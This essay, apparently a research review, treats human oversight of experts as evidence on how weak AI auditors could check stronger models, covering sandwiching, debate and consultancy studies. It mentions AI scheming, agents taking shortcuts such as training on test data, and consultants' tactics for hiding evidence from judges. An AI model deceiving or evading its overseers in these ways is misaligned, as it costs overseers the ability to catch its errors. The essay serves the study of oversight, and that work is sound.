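# Less-expert people overseeing experts, as evidence on weak AI auditors

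## The question and how human cases bear on it

AI models now write software, run experiments and operate other programs for hours at a time, and they produce more work than people have time to read. Developers have begun to give part of the checking to other AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do research while a monitor, another AI, read their code and blocked shortcuts such as training on the test data. The agents and the monitor both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor was therefore as capable as the agents, but a developer who doubts whether a model is trustworthy has the same reason to doubt a monitor that runs on it.

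The alternative is a *weak AI auditor*, a less capable model that checks a more capable one. This is appealing because a model can do little damage in a field where it has little skill, and developers have several ways to keep a model weak at chosen tasks. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts them into changes to the training data (leaving out dangerous material), changes to the training itself (including "unlearning", which tries to remove an ability the model has already learned) and filters on the finished system's inputs and outputs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reason to trust simpler models in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). *Scheming*, in which an AI secretly works against its developers to gain power, requires a model that understands its own situation, makes plans and pursues long-term goals, so a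 model without those traits will not scheme, though it may still make many mistakes.

A model that knows nothing about breaking into computers is no use to an attacker, but the same ignorance may make it miss a break-in in another model's code when it works as an auditor. The question is how much such an auditor would catch, and what would help it catch more.

People have faced a version of this problem for much longer than AI developers have. Lay jurors weigh the testimony of scientists, reviewers approve code by programmers more skilled than they are, and government inspectors examine banks and aircraft makers that know their own business better than any inspector does. From here on, the *overseer* is the person, institution or model that does the checking, and the *overseen party* is the one whose work or conduct is checked. Unlike most laboratory tests of AI models, the human record includes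 overseen parties who lied for real gain, and it covers enough years for some of the lies to have come out. But what helps a person may not help a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges became more accurate after reading two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, while weaker AI judges got no comparable gain in most settings.

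### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this kind of oversight will usually fail. He is arguing against the hope that AI models could do most of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

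Wentworth thinks this is roughly what happens whenever people pay for thinking they could not do themselves. An unscrupulous expert can deliver work that looks right to the client while hiding everything wrong with it, and can presumably make good money doing so. An honest expert can misjudge what the client wants, or the two can talk at length and wrongly believe they have understood each other.

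The problem is worse because the client also has to choose the expert. Wentworth borrows the essayist Paul Graham's example of a company that cannot fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer, because its managers have no taste and cannot recognise one. With AI, the corresponding choice is which behaviour to train or prompt for, and a trainer who cannot tell expert reasoning from a good imitation will reward both. Finally, a client in this position does not find out that anything went wrong, so they cannot correct the mistake by trial and error, as buyers usually do.

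His remedy is for the client to learn the subject. He thinks better interfaces could probably help a good deal too, but their designers must be experts in the subject or work closely with one, since nobody else knows which mistakes the interface should prevent. He expects that a client who understands somewhat more will usually miss somewhat less. For anyone considering a weak AI auditor, this is the most hopeful part of the argument, and human cases can test it.

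A commenter under the post replied with the example of the Apollo programme. Apollo 11 was very hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. President Kennedy could have offered a $500 million prize for a moon landing without being able to design a rocket. On this view, a non-expert can safely delegate a project if its success is easy to verify, the sponsor can state the goal and offer a sufficient reward, and the experts can actually do it. The commenter added that Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his age had no standard method for testing whether a medicine worked. In a separate review beneath Wentworth's post, another reader based the same hope on the more general principle that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer wrote that if this were mostly false, even someone who had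 solved alignment could not convince other people of it.

Wentworth was not persuaded. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) he traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this one point: Christiano, as Wentworth reads him, thinks checking is generally easy, and so expects delegation to work. Wentworth looks round his own house and sees the opposite. If he researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator in depth, he believes, he would usually find it bad in some way that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. The manufacturer has no reason to fix it, because buyers do not notice either. (One reader replied that researching popular products had mostly turned up good points, which suggests how hard it would be to settle the matter by swapping anecdotes.)

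The two sides are largely describing different jobs. A moon landing is a single conspicuous event that a contractor cannot fake with better marketing. An auditor who certifies that a program has no security holes has to rule out every possible hole, and no single event shows that the auditor has succeeded. The discussion under the 2024 post includes a case in between, in which a hundred workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part is right. When the product fails, everyone can see the failure, but nobody can tell without a long and expensive investigation whether the worker who made a particular connector did the job properly.

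Confirming a flaw can also be much easier than finding one. A reader who could never have found a security hole may easily recognise it once somebody points to the line and demonstrates the attack. An overseer too weak to find flaws may therefore still be able to judge what a more capable searcher reports, provided the searcher is willing to report what it finds.

### Work that experiment or proof can test

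Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the skill needed to produce it. Some work aims to improve a number, and people can check whether it improved. Physics and biology need more interpretation, but experiments correct mistaken interpretations, as proofs correct mistakes in mathematics. People evaluate what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, long-range forecasting and some political argument, by thinking and arguing about it. They do not see the answer afterwards, or at least not before they have to act. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual leap, but it is testable because it made predictions. Carlsmith considers the human record good where experiment or proof is available and rather poor where it is not, and he takes persistent disagreement among philosophers as a sign of this.

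Alignment research includes both sorts. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues worked at the testable end. They tried to train small models out of ten bad habits, among them deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and benchmarks scored every attempt, including one the agents never saw. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten habits, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. An overseer could read a method's score without understanding the method, but would need to know that the score measures the right thing. The project's paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the result may not carry over to open-ended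 research that is hard to supervise. In that kind of research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect systematic errors that nobody detects (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

A weak overseer may do well with a good test but badly with only its own judgement. In most of the human cases, the overseer relies on both. A financial auditor, for instance, can test whether a bank balance exists but has to judge whether a manager's estimate of future losses is reasonable.

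### What the overseer lacks and what the overseen party hides

An overseer has an *information gap* if they could understand the decisive evidence but have not seen it, and a *knowledge gap* if they have the evidence but lack the training to interpret it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind experiments with both gaps, in which AI models argued before an AI judge. For some questions, the answer was in an article that only the arguing models could read. For others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the judge had the same material as the arguing models, so a weaker judge was at a disadvantage only in skill and reasoning.

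The right document can close an information gap, but a knowledge gap can remain even after full disclosure. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the job split into small parts and AI models debating the relevant considerations for them. Many real overseers have both gaps, and hindsight makes the two hard to tell apart. A document that looks damning after a company collapses may have meant nothing to the inspector who held it a year earlier.

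It also matters in any case whether the overseen party made an honest mistake or was hiding something. For financial auditors, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, defines a false figure as an error if the action behind it was unintentional and a fraud if it was intentional. According to the standard, auditors are more likely to miss a fraud than an error, and procedures that work against error may fail against fraud. This is because fraudsters may forge documents, deliberately leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor, as Britain's Financial Reporting Council explains in its own version of the standard. The IAASB text adds that fraud by senior managers is harder to detect than fraud by ordinary employees, because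 managers can often alter the records or override controls meant to prevent fraud by others.

Carlsmith makes the same point about software. A manager's review of an employee's code may catch innocent bugs but miss ones the employee is trying to hide. He adds that the good human record in physics and biology comes from fields where reviewers seldom had to withstand deliberate sabotage. Peer review of honest work is therefore limited evidence about overseeing an AI model that might conceal its conduct, and the fraud cases are more valuable than their small number would suggest. They also show the worth of an *independent check*, meaning evidence from a source that the overseen party does not control. For example, a letter from the bank is an independent check on a company's cash, but a bank statement handed over by the company is not.

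### Counting what an overseer catches

Suppose an overseer examines 100 pieces of work, 10 of which are flawed. The overseer flags 12 and is right about 6.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed work | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound work | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real flaws that the overseer finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. A *false acceptance* happens when the overseer approves flawed work, which this one does four times. A *false alarm* happens when the overseer objects to sound work, which this one does six times, or for a little under 7% of the 90 sound pieces.

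Overall accuracy is a poor guide when flaws are rare. This overseer judged 90 of the 100 pieces correctly, and so would somebody who approved the whole pile unread, with a detection rate of zero. Somebody who flagged the whole pile would find every flaw and raise 90 false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarms beside it. (Accuracy is more useful in experiments where a judge picks between two answers, one right and one wrong. Guessing then gives 50%.)

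Outside an experiment, the overseer would not normally know that ten pieces were flawed. The overseer would know only that investigation confirmed six of the twelve flags and that the other 88 pieces were approved. The detection rate could be anywhere from 100%, if all 88 are sound, to about 6% (6 out of 94), if all 88 are flawed. The overseer's own files are consistent with both figures and with many in between. A longer list of confirmed frauds does not help much either, since it may reflect better inspectors or more fraud.

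Researchers can get around the problem with a *planted-flaw test*, in which they insert known flaws and count how many the overseer finds. But a flaw invented for a test may be easier or harder to spot than one someone really meant to hide. In real cases, misses come to light later, if at all, through a crash, a bankruptcy or a confession. Famous failures are also a skewed sample, because they became famous when an overseer missed something. Researchers can use them to learn how overseers go wrong, but not to estimate how often.

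Five questions apply to every case:

1. What did the overseer lack: information, knowledge, or something more ordinary such as time or authority?
2. Was the overseen party trying to deceive?
3. Does anyone know the true number of flaws?
4. How much did the overseer catch, and with how many false alarms?
5. What decided the outcome?

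## Non-experts checking a chatbot's answers to expert questions

The simplest way for a non-expert to check an expert's answer is to look it up. GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, gives an idea of how well this works. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof". Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, with an average of more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access. People who held a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting flaws the experts identified in hindsight.

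Somebody who knew 12 answers in every 100 and guessed the other 88 would also score 34%. The non-experts had the whole web in front of them, so what they lacked was mostly knowledge rather than information. (The writers set out to defeat web search, so non-experts would presumably do better on ordinary technical questions.)

But a person checking a chatbot has its answer and reasoning as well as a browser, and can ask it questions. Researchers use *sandwiching* experiments to test whether this makes up for the person's missing knowledge.

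### Sandwiching

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), written while she worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. Her opening example was health advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had absorbed far more medical knowledge than the average internet forum user, but it tended to imitate one instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

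Sandwiching tests this with two groups of people, one more capable than the model at some task and one less capable. Translation between English and French is one of Cotra's examples. First, people fluent in both languages train a model with their own translations and feedback, which sets the standard to match. Then a second group, fluent in only one of the languages and perhaps with just a dictionary for the other, tries to get equally good translations using any method that does not rely on the bilinguals' expertise. Researchers then compare the results with the standard. Cotra expected the less capable group to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, or a way to split the problem among many people.

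A commenter on Cotra's post wanted the experts and all their data kept out of the second group's training process, and Cotra agreed that this was a major goal. Sandwiching is practice for a time when a model is better than every human at some task and no expert can grade it. Cotra hoped that a method that worked in several subjects, and for people at several skill levels, would keep working after the model surpassed the best experts.

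Another commenter compared the second group to a business owner who writes a contract with a lawyer's help, and thought an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better one.

### The first trial

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with the model but not train it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The model had 52 billion parameters and was much weaker than today's chatbots.

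Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Many need specialist knowledge, so participants mainly faced a knowledge gap. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story and mainly faced an information gap.

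Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group because those two beat the model, scoring 84% and 89% unaided. Including them would have defeated the purpose of the design, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

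| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model at its best and much higher than people working alone. Participants described sensible ways of questioning it. On MMLU, some asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model stayed consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, which is an independent check because the model had no control over the story's text.

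Participants' average confidence on MMLU also rose, from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underrating their answers to overrating them. The pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers were therefore given with maximum confidence. The pooling rule multiplies people's individual probabilities, which quickly pushes the pooled confidence to the maximum. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

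### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Four years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to find out where the gain had come from. On MMLU, longer conversations ended in worse answers, the opposite of what might be expected if careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they finished with the right answer and 5.6 when they finished with a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a wider gap when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

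Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This is only one reading of the transcripts, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. The suggestion fits the results on QuALITY, where the pattern did not appear and nobody could know the answer in advance because it depended on a story they had not read.

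A made-up example shows how much a person and a model can gain by working together. A person faces 100 questions with four options each, knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60. Alone, they get 40 plus a quarter of 60, which is 55. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 plus 36, or 76. That is 21 points more than the person alone and 16 more than the model alone. But the model got 24 of the 60 copied answers wrong, and the person accepted all of them.

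Now keep the person the same and improve the model:

| Model alone | Person deferring when unsure | Gain over the model | Model errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76 | 16 | 24 of 24 |
| 80 | 88 | 8 | 12 of 12 |
| 95 | 97 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 95, with every error on a question the person does not know | 95 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The whole gain comes from questions that the person can answer and the model cannot. These become fewer as the model learns more, and the last row has none. The pair would then do worse than the model alone if the person were wrong about even a few of the things they think they know. In every row, the person catches none of the model's errors on the questions where they needed the model.

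The same arithmetic comes close to what Bowman and colleagues observed. A person who knew about 43 answers in 100 and guessed the rest would get the unaided score of 57%. Add a model that is right 57% of the time on the other 57 questions, and the pair should score about 76%. The real pairs scored 75%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people know exactly which answers they know, and using the model's best score of 66% would give 80% instead. Still, the participants could have achieved their MMLU result without catching any of the model's mistakes.

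This counts against Cotra's hope that methods that work at several levels of skill will keep working. Deferring to the model when unsure would pass a sandwiching test in any subject where the person and the model know different things, but it would fail with no visible sign once the model knew everything its overseer did. A sandwiching study therefore needs to report both how often the pair was right and how often people caught the model's errors on questions they could not answer themselves.

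### Questions that participants could not already answer

Recchia and colleagues next chose subjects in which few participants would know anything useful: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers each, so guessing would score 50% on average. Participants first answered on their own and scored 55%. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot of the time, for as long as they liked, typically taking about seven minutes per question. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly before the experiment.

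The model alone scored 75%, significantly better than the 69% scored by people who questioned it. A second group first read short arguments that the model had written for both answers, a one-turn form of debate. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The arguments seemed to help when the model's original answer was wrong, but this comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

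Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong. They finished with the right answer in 72 of those cases, a detection rate of 38%. This rate somewhat overstates how well they spotted errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had simply given the right answer this time. In 40, the participant had noticed the chatbot contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by asking in several ways. The rest were mostly luck or slips, including four cases where people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

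The two groups together scored 71%, which implies that they also failed to settle on about 18% of the model's correct answers. In 100 typical questions, the model would make 25 errors. Participants would correct about 9 of these but get about 13 other questions wrong that the model got right, so they would score four points below it.

The balance is harder to achieve with a better model. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. If the model is right 75% of the time, an overseer must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones to do more good than harm. If it is right 95% of the time, they must reject wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate for right ones.

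However, an auditor who doubts an answer could pass it to someone better qualified instead of overruling it. About 41% of the answers these participants turned against were wrong, compared with 25% of all answers, so their doubts would have been somewhat useful for deciding which answers an expert should check first.

The chatbot was not trying to deceive anyone. Looking for contradictions works when a model's answers are muddled, but Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail when the model deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

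### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

People can check little in seven minutes without outside sources, so the main study gave them more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers based in the United Kingdom, most of them university graduates, each answered 48 questions, 12 each in contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban translation. One Lojban question asked which of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better, when the two differed by a single word. Experts had written or checked the questions, and the researchers had reworded the law and surgery ones so that a search would not find the originals.

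Participants first used a slider to rate how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted their ratings. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and adjusted their ratings a final time. Half the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer to that question. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

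The group with the research questions finished with 73% accuracy and the group without them with 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Copying GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and it did not improve their accuracy.

Laziness doesn't obviously explain the results, since participants earned $17.50 a question and the 39 people in the second of two waves could earn another $15 for each right answer. In the first wave, the group with GPT-4's research questions did slightly worse than the other group. In the second wave, the difference disappeared, but neither group did meaningfully better than GPT-4.

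On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. The research had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But an overseer is needed to catch wrong answers, and on those the research moved participants in the wrong direction.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants' notes show that many of them treated a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. One, who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", concluded that the AI must be right. Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because it was usually correct. Others checked individual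 statements in GPT-4's explanation, found that they were true, and became surer of the conclusion. This is a poor test, because an argument can contain many true statements and still go wrong at one step.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing. Suppose research would expose one wrong answer in five and would never cast doubt on a right one. A person who starts out 75% confident should rise to about 79% after finding no problem, even if the answer is wrong, and drop to zero after finding one. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. In the study it rose, so people were giving too much weight to finding nothing.

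GPT-4's research questions did little to prevent this. Experts reviewed the questions it had written for its 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% were. Every set of six included at least one useful question, but participants could not easily tell which, and many of the questions would have taken a long time to research properly.

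Ten other people answered the same questions using web search alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers, and Recchia and colleagues report that they also averaged 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main study, while another two did worse than almost everybody. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, so it proves little. Still, GPT-4 alone, web search alone and the two together all scored about the same, which is odd because two sources of similar quality should be more accurate together than either alone if they make different mistakes. People who had read GPT-4's answer may have mostly searched for support for it instead of using the web as an independent check.

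An overseer might do better to research the question before seeing the model's answer. One participant in the trial by Bowman and colleagues thought so too, and asked the model for separate facts first to avoid being "primed into believing false answers". This is harder when the overseer can guess what the model will claim. Somebody asked to judge whether a model is trustworthy already knows it will present itself as trustworthy, and may be inclined to agree because it has been right about so much else.

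Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two simple kinds of help, on questions with two possible answers, and that the research questions were of middling quality. They did not test multi-round debates, and they think the bias may be weaker with better methods or expert judges. The main study was designed to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

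Recchia and colleagues recommend a tougher comparison for future studies. Many experiments on debate compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who trusts such a model completely scores 50%, which is easy to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it favours, so trusting it already gives good results. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

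### People working with an AI that is better than they are

The choice of comparison also matters outside sandwiching. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that many studies find people improve with AI advice simply because the AI is more accurate than they are. A person can get that improvement by always following the advice, so it doesn't show that the person contributes anything. A more demanding test is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

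*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

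For a weak overseer, that average matters less than whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a single study, including two in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems in the review, the person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

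The fake-review figures closely resemble those from the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people scored 55% alone and 69% with a model that scored 75%. So their result was not peculiar to Lojban or to one chatbot. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level did not help on average. But the experiments cover very different tasks, and their results vary widely. Most of the AI systems also predate recent chatbots, and few of the experiments were designed to test oversight.

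*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. In the same studies, it found that the typical participant had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no chance to find out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with feedback, where people learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, though the evidence was tentative. The difference was larger when people also saw the AI's explanations. With feedback, the combination beat the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30, and without it the combination fell short by 0.31. People may need to see explanations turn out right and wrong before they can tell good ones from bad. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment,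 so other differences between them may explain the result.

The trial by Bowman and colleagues may have gone so well partly because they showed participants the right answer after every question. But participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

Feedback also requires someone who knows the answers, and a developer overseeing a model on new work has no answer key. The nearest substitute is practice on old cases or planted flaws, where the answers are known. An overseer could use this practice to learn which of the model's explanations to distrust, as long as the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in its real work.

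## Judges who cannot see the text the experts are arguing about

The chatbots in those experiments made mistakes but did not try to mislead anyone, and their overseers mostly lacked knowledge. In another group of experiments, from 2022 to 2024, some of the experts were trying to deceive the judge, and the judge lacked only the text of a short story that the experts had read.

Most of these experiments test *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to oversee AI models more capable than their overseers. Two equally capable experts argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. Debate should work if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because honesty is then the best way to win.

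### The hidden-text design

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Of their 19 participants, 12 came from New York University's debating team and six were researchers on the project. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had also used. The researchers kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They reduced the four answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Since the stories were old science fiction, general knowledge was little help. In 91% of debates, the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

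Both debaters read the story, and each defended the answer the researchers assigned. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask questions, then chose whether to continue.

In a *consultancy*, the judge sees the same two answers but talks to only one expert, the consultant, who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. The consultant gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so the judge can see as much text as in a debate.

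Judges competed on a leaderboard, with a score for each session of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Ignoring the small charge for continuing, a judge who says 50% scores −1. Saying 90% scores −0.15 if the favoured answer is right and −3.3 if it is wrong. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round was unlikely to help.

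### One question argued twice

Michael and colleagues include a question that one judge got right in a debate and another got wrong in a consultancy. They picked it as an illustration, so it is not a typical result. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans (answer A, which is right) or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans (answer B).

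The debater for B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The debater for A quoted a later scene in which the Cubans, after their arrest, claim to have been "framed by a fat little Russian". The judge leaned 70% towards B, but asked whether the Russian was Pashkov and told B's debater to quote the whole arms sale.

A's debater replied with a line in which Pashkov, asked for his hospital gown size, calls himself "short and fat". The judge moved to 60% for A and asked how the Cubans had been framed. A's debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice he got from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and a later report that the invoice had been found there. B's debater finally quoted from the sale, as the judge had asked, but the quote included the moment when Pashkov pocketed that invoice. The judge noticed that B's debater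 had not disputed any of A's evidence, and finished 99% sure of A.

In the consultancy, the expert had to argue for B and began with the same line about a disturbance near the United States. The judge kept asking questions, including what evidence a dishonest debater would use for A. The expert mentioned the Cubans' arrest and the weapons found, said A would be a "tough sell", and left out the Cubans' claim that a Russian had framed them. The judge had seen the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but not the one showing where it ended up. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After 11 turns, the judge chose B with 60% confidence, suspecting that the expert might be hiding something.

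The second judge would have understood the planted invoice immediately but did not know to ask about it. The first judge didn't need to ask, because A's debater knew the story and brought up the invoice to win.

### How often judges were right

Across the experiment, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0. The highest possible score was probably about 92.5%, because a few questions had doubtful answers.

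If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is moderate. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the mix of participants was different, but allowing for differences between judges barely changed the result.

The consultancies also work as a planted-flaw test, since the researchers knew which consultants were lying. Judges detected the lie only 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have believed roughly 88% of the honest consultants, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. Their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have received for answering 50% at the start and stopping there. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall, but even without it they would have scored no better than −1, because they were too confident when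 they were wrong.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert, and found no clear difference in judge accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less than the human debaters and repeated itself. As a consultant it was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. This was a 2023 model, so the result doesn't show how well current models can deceive.

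A few months later, AI debaters had become good enough for debate to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy that could not see the story chose the one most likely to persuade. Twenty-one trained human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a three-round debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. Letting judges ask questions between rounds did not make debate more accurate.

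The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In 100 debates, a judge would make about 4 mistakes in the 65 confident verdicts and 8 in the other 35.

### How judges went wrong

Both teams read through the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. A single verdict could have several.

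| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a lying consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Honest expert used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |

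The percentages for Michael and colleagues come from only about 25 mistakes in each procedure, but the two studies agree on the main cause of judges' mistakes. Usually an honest debater had failed to use a helpful quotation or, in consultancies, a lying consultant had held one back. After some sessions, participants in the first study discussed tactics and advised lying consultants to deny that any contrary evidence existed, or to seem cooperative if the judge grew suspicious. As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether the consultant is honest or hiding it.

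Judges could easily have avoided some of their mistakes. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues studied, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the honest debater had no chance to answer. The two best judges made no errors in 36 debates between them, while the others were right just under 80% of the time. Both had co-written the paper, and one later guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%. Their record is encouraging, but they had designed the experiment, and they stand out partly because they were the best of a larger group.

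### More persuasive experts

Khan and colleagues made 20 AI debaters of varying skill and ranked them in a tournament by how often they persuaded an AI judge. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was right more often with the more persuasive debaters, but more persuasive consultants led to more wrong verdicts.

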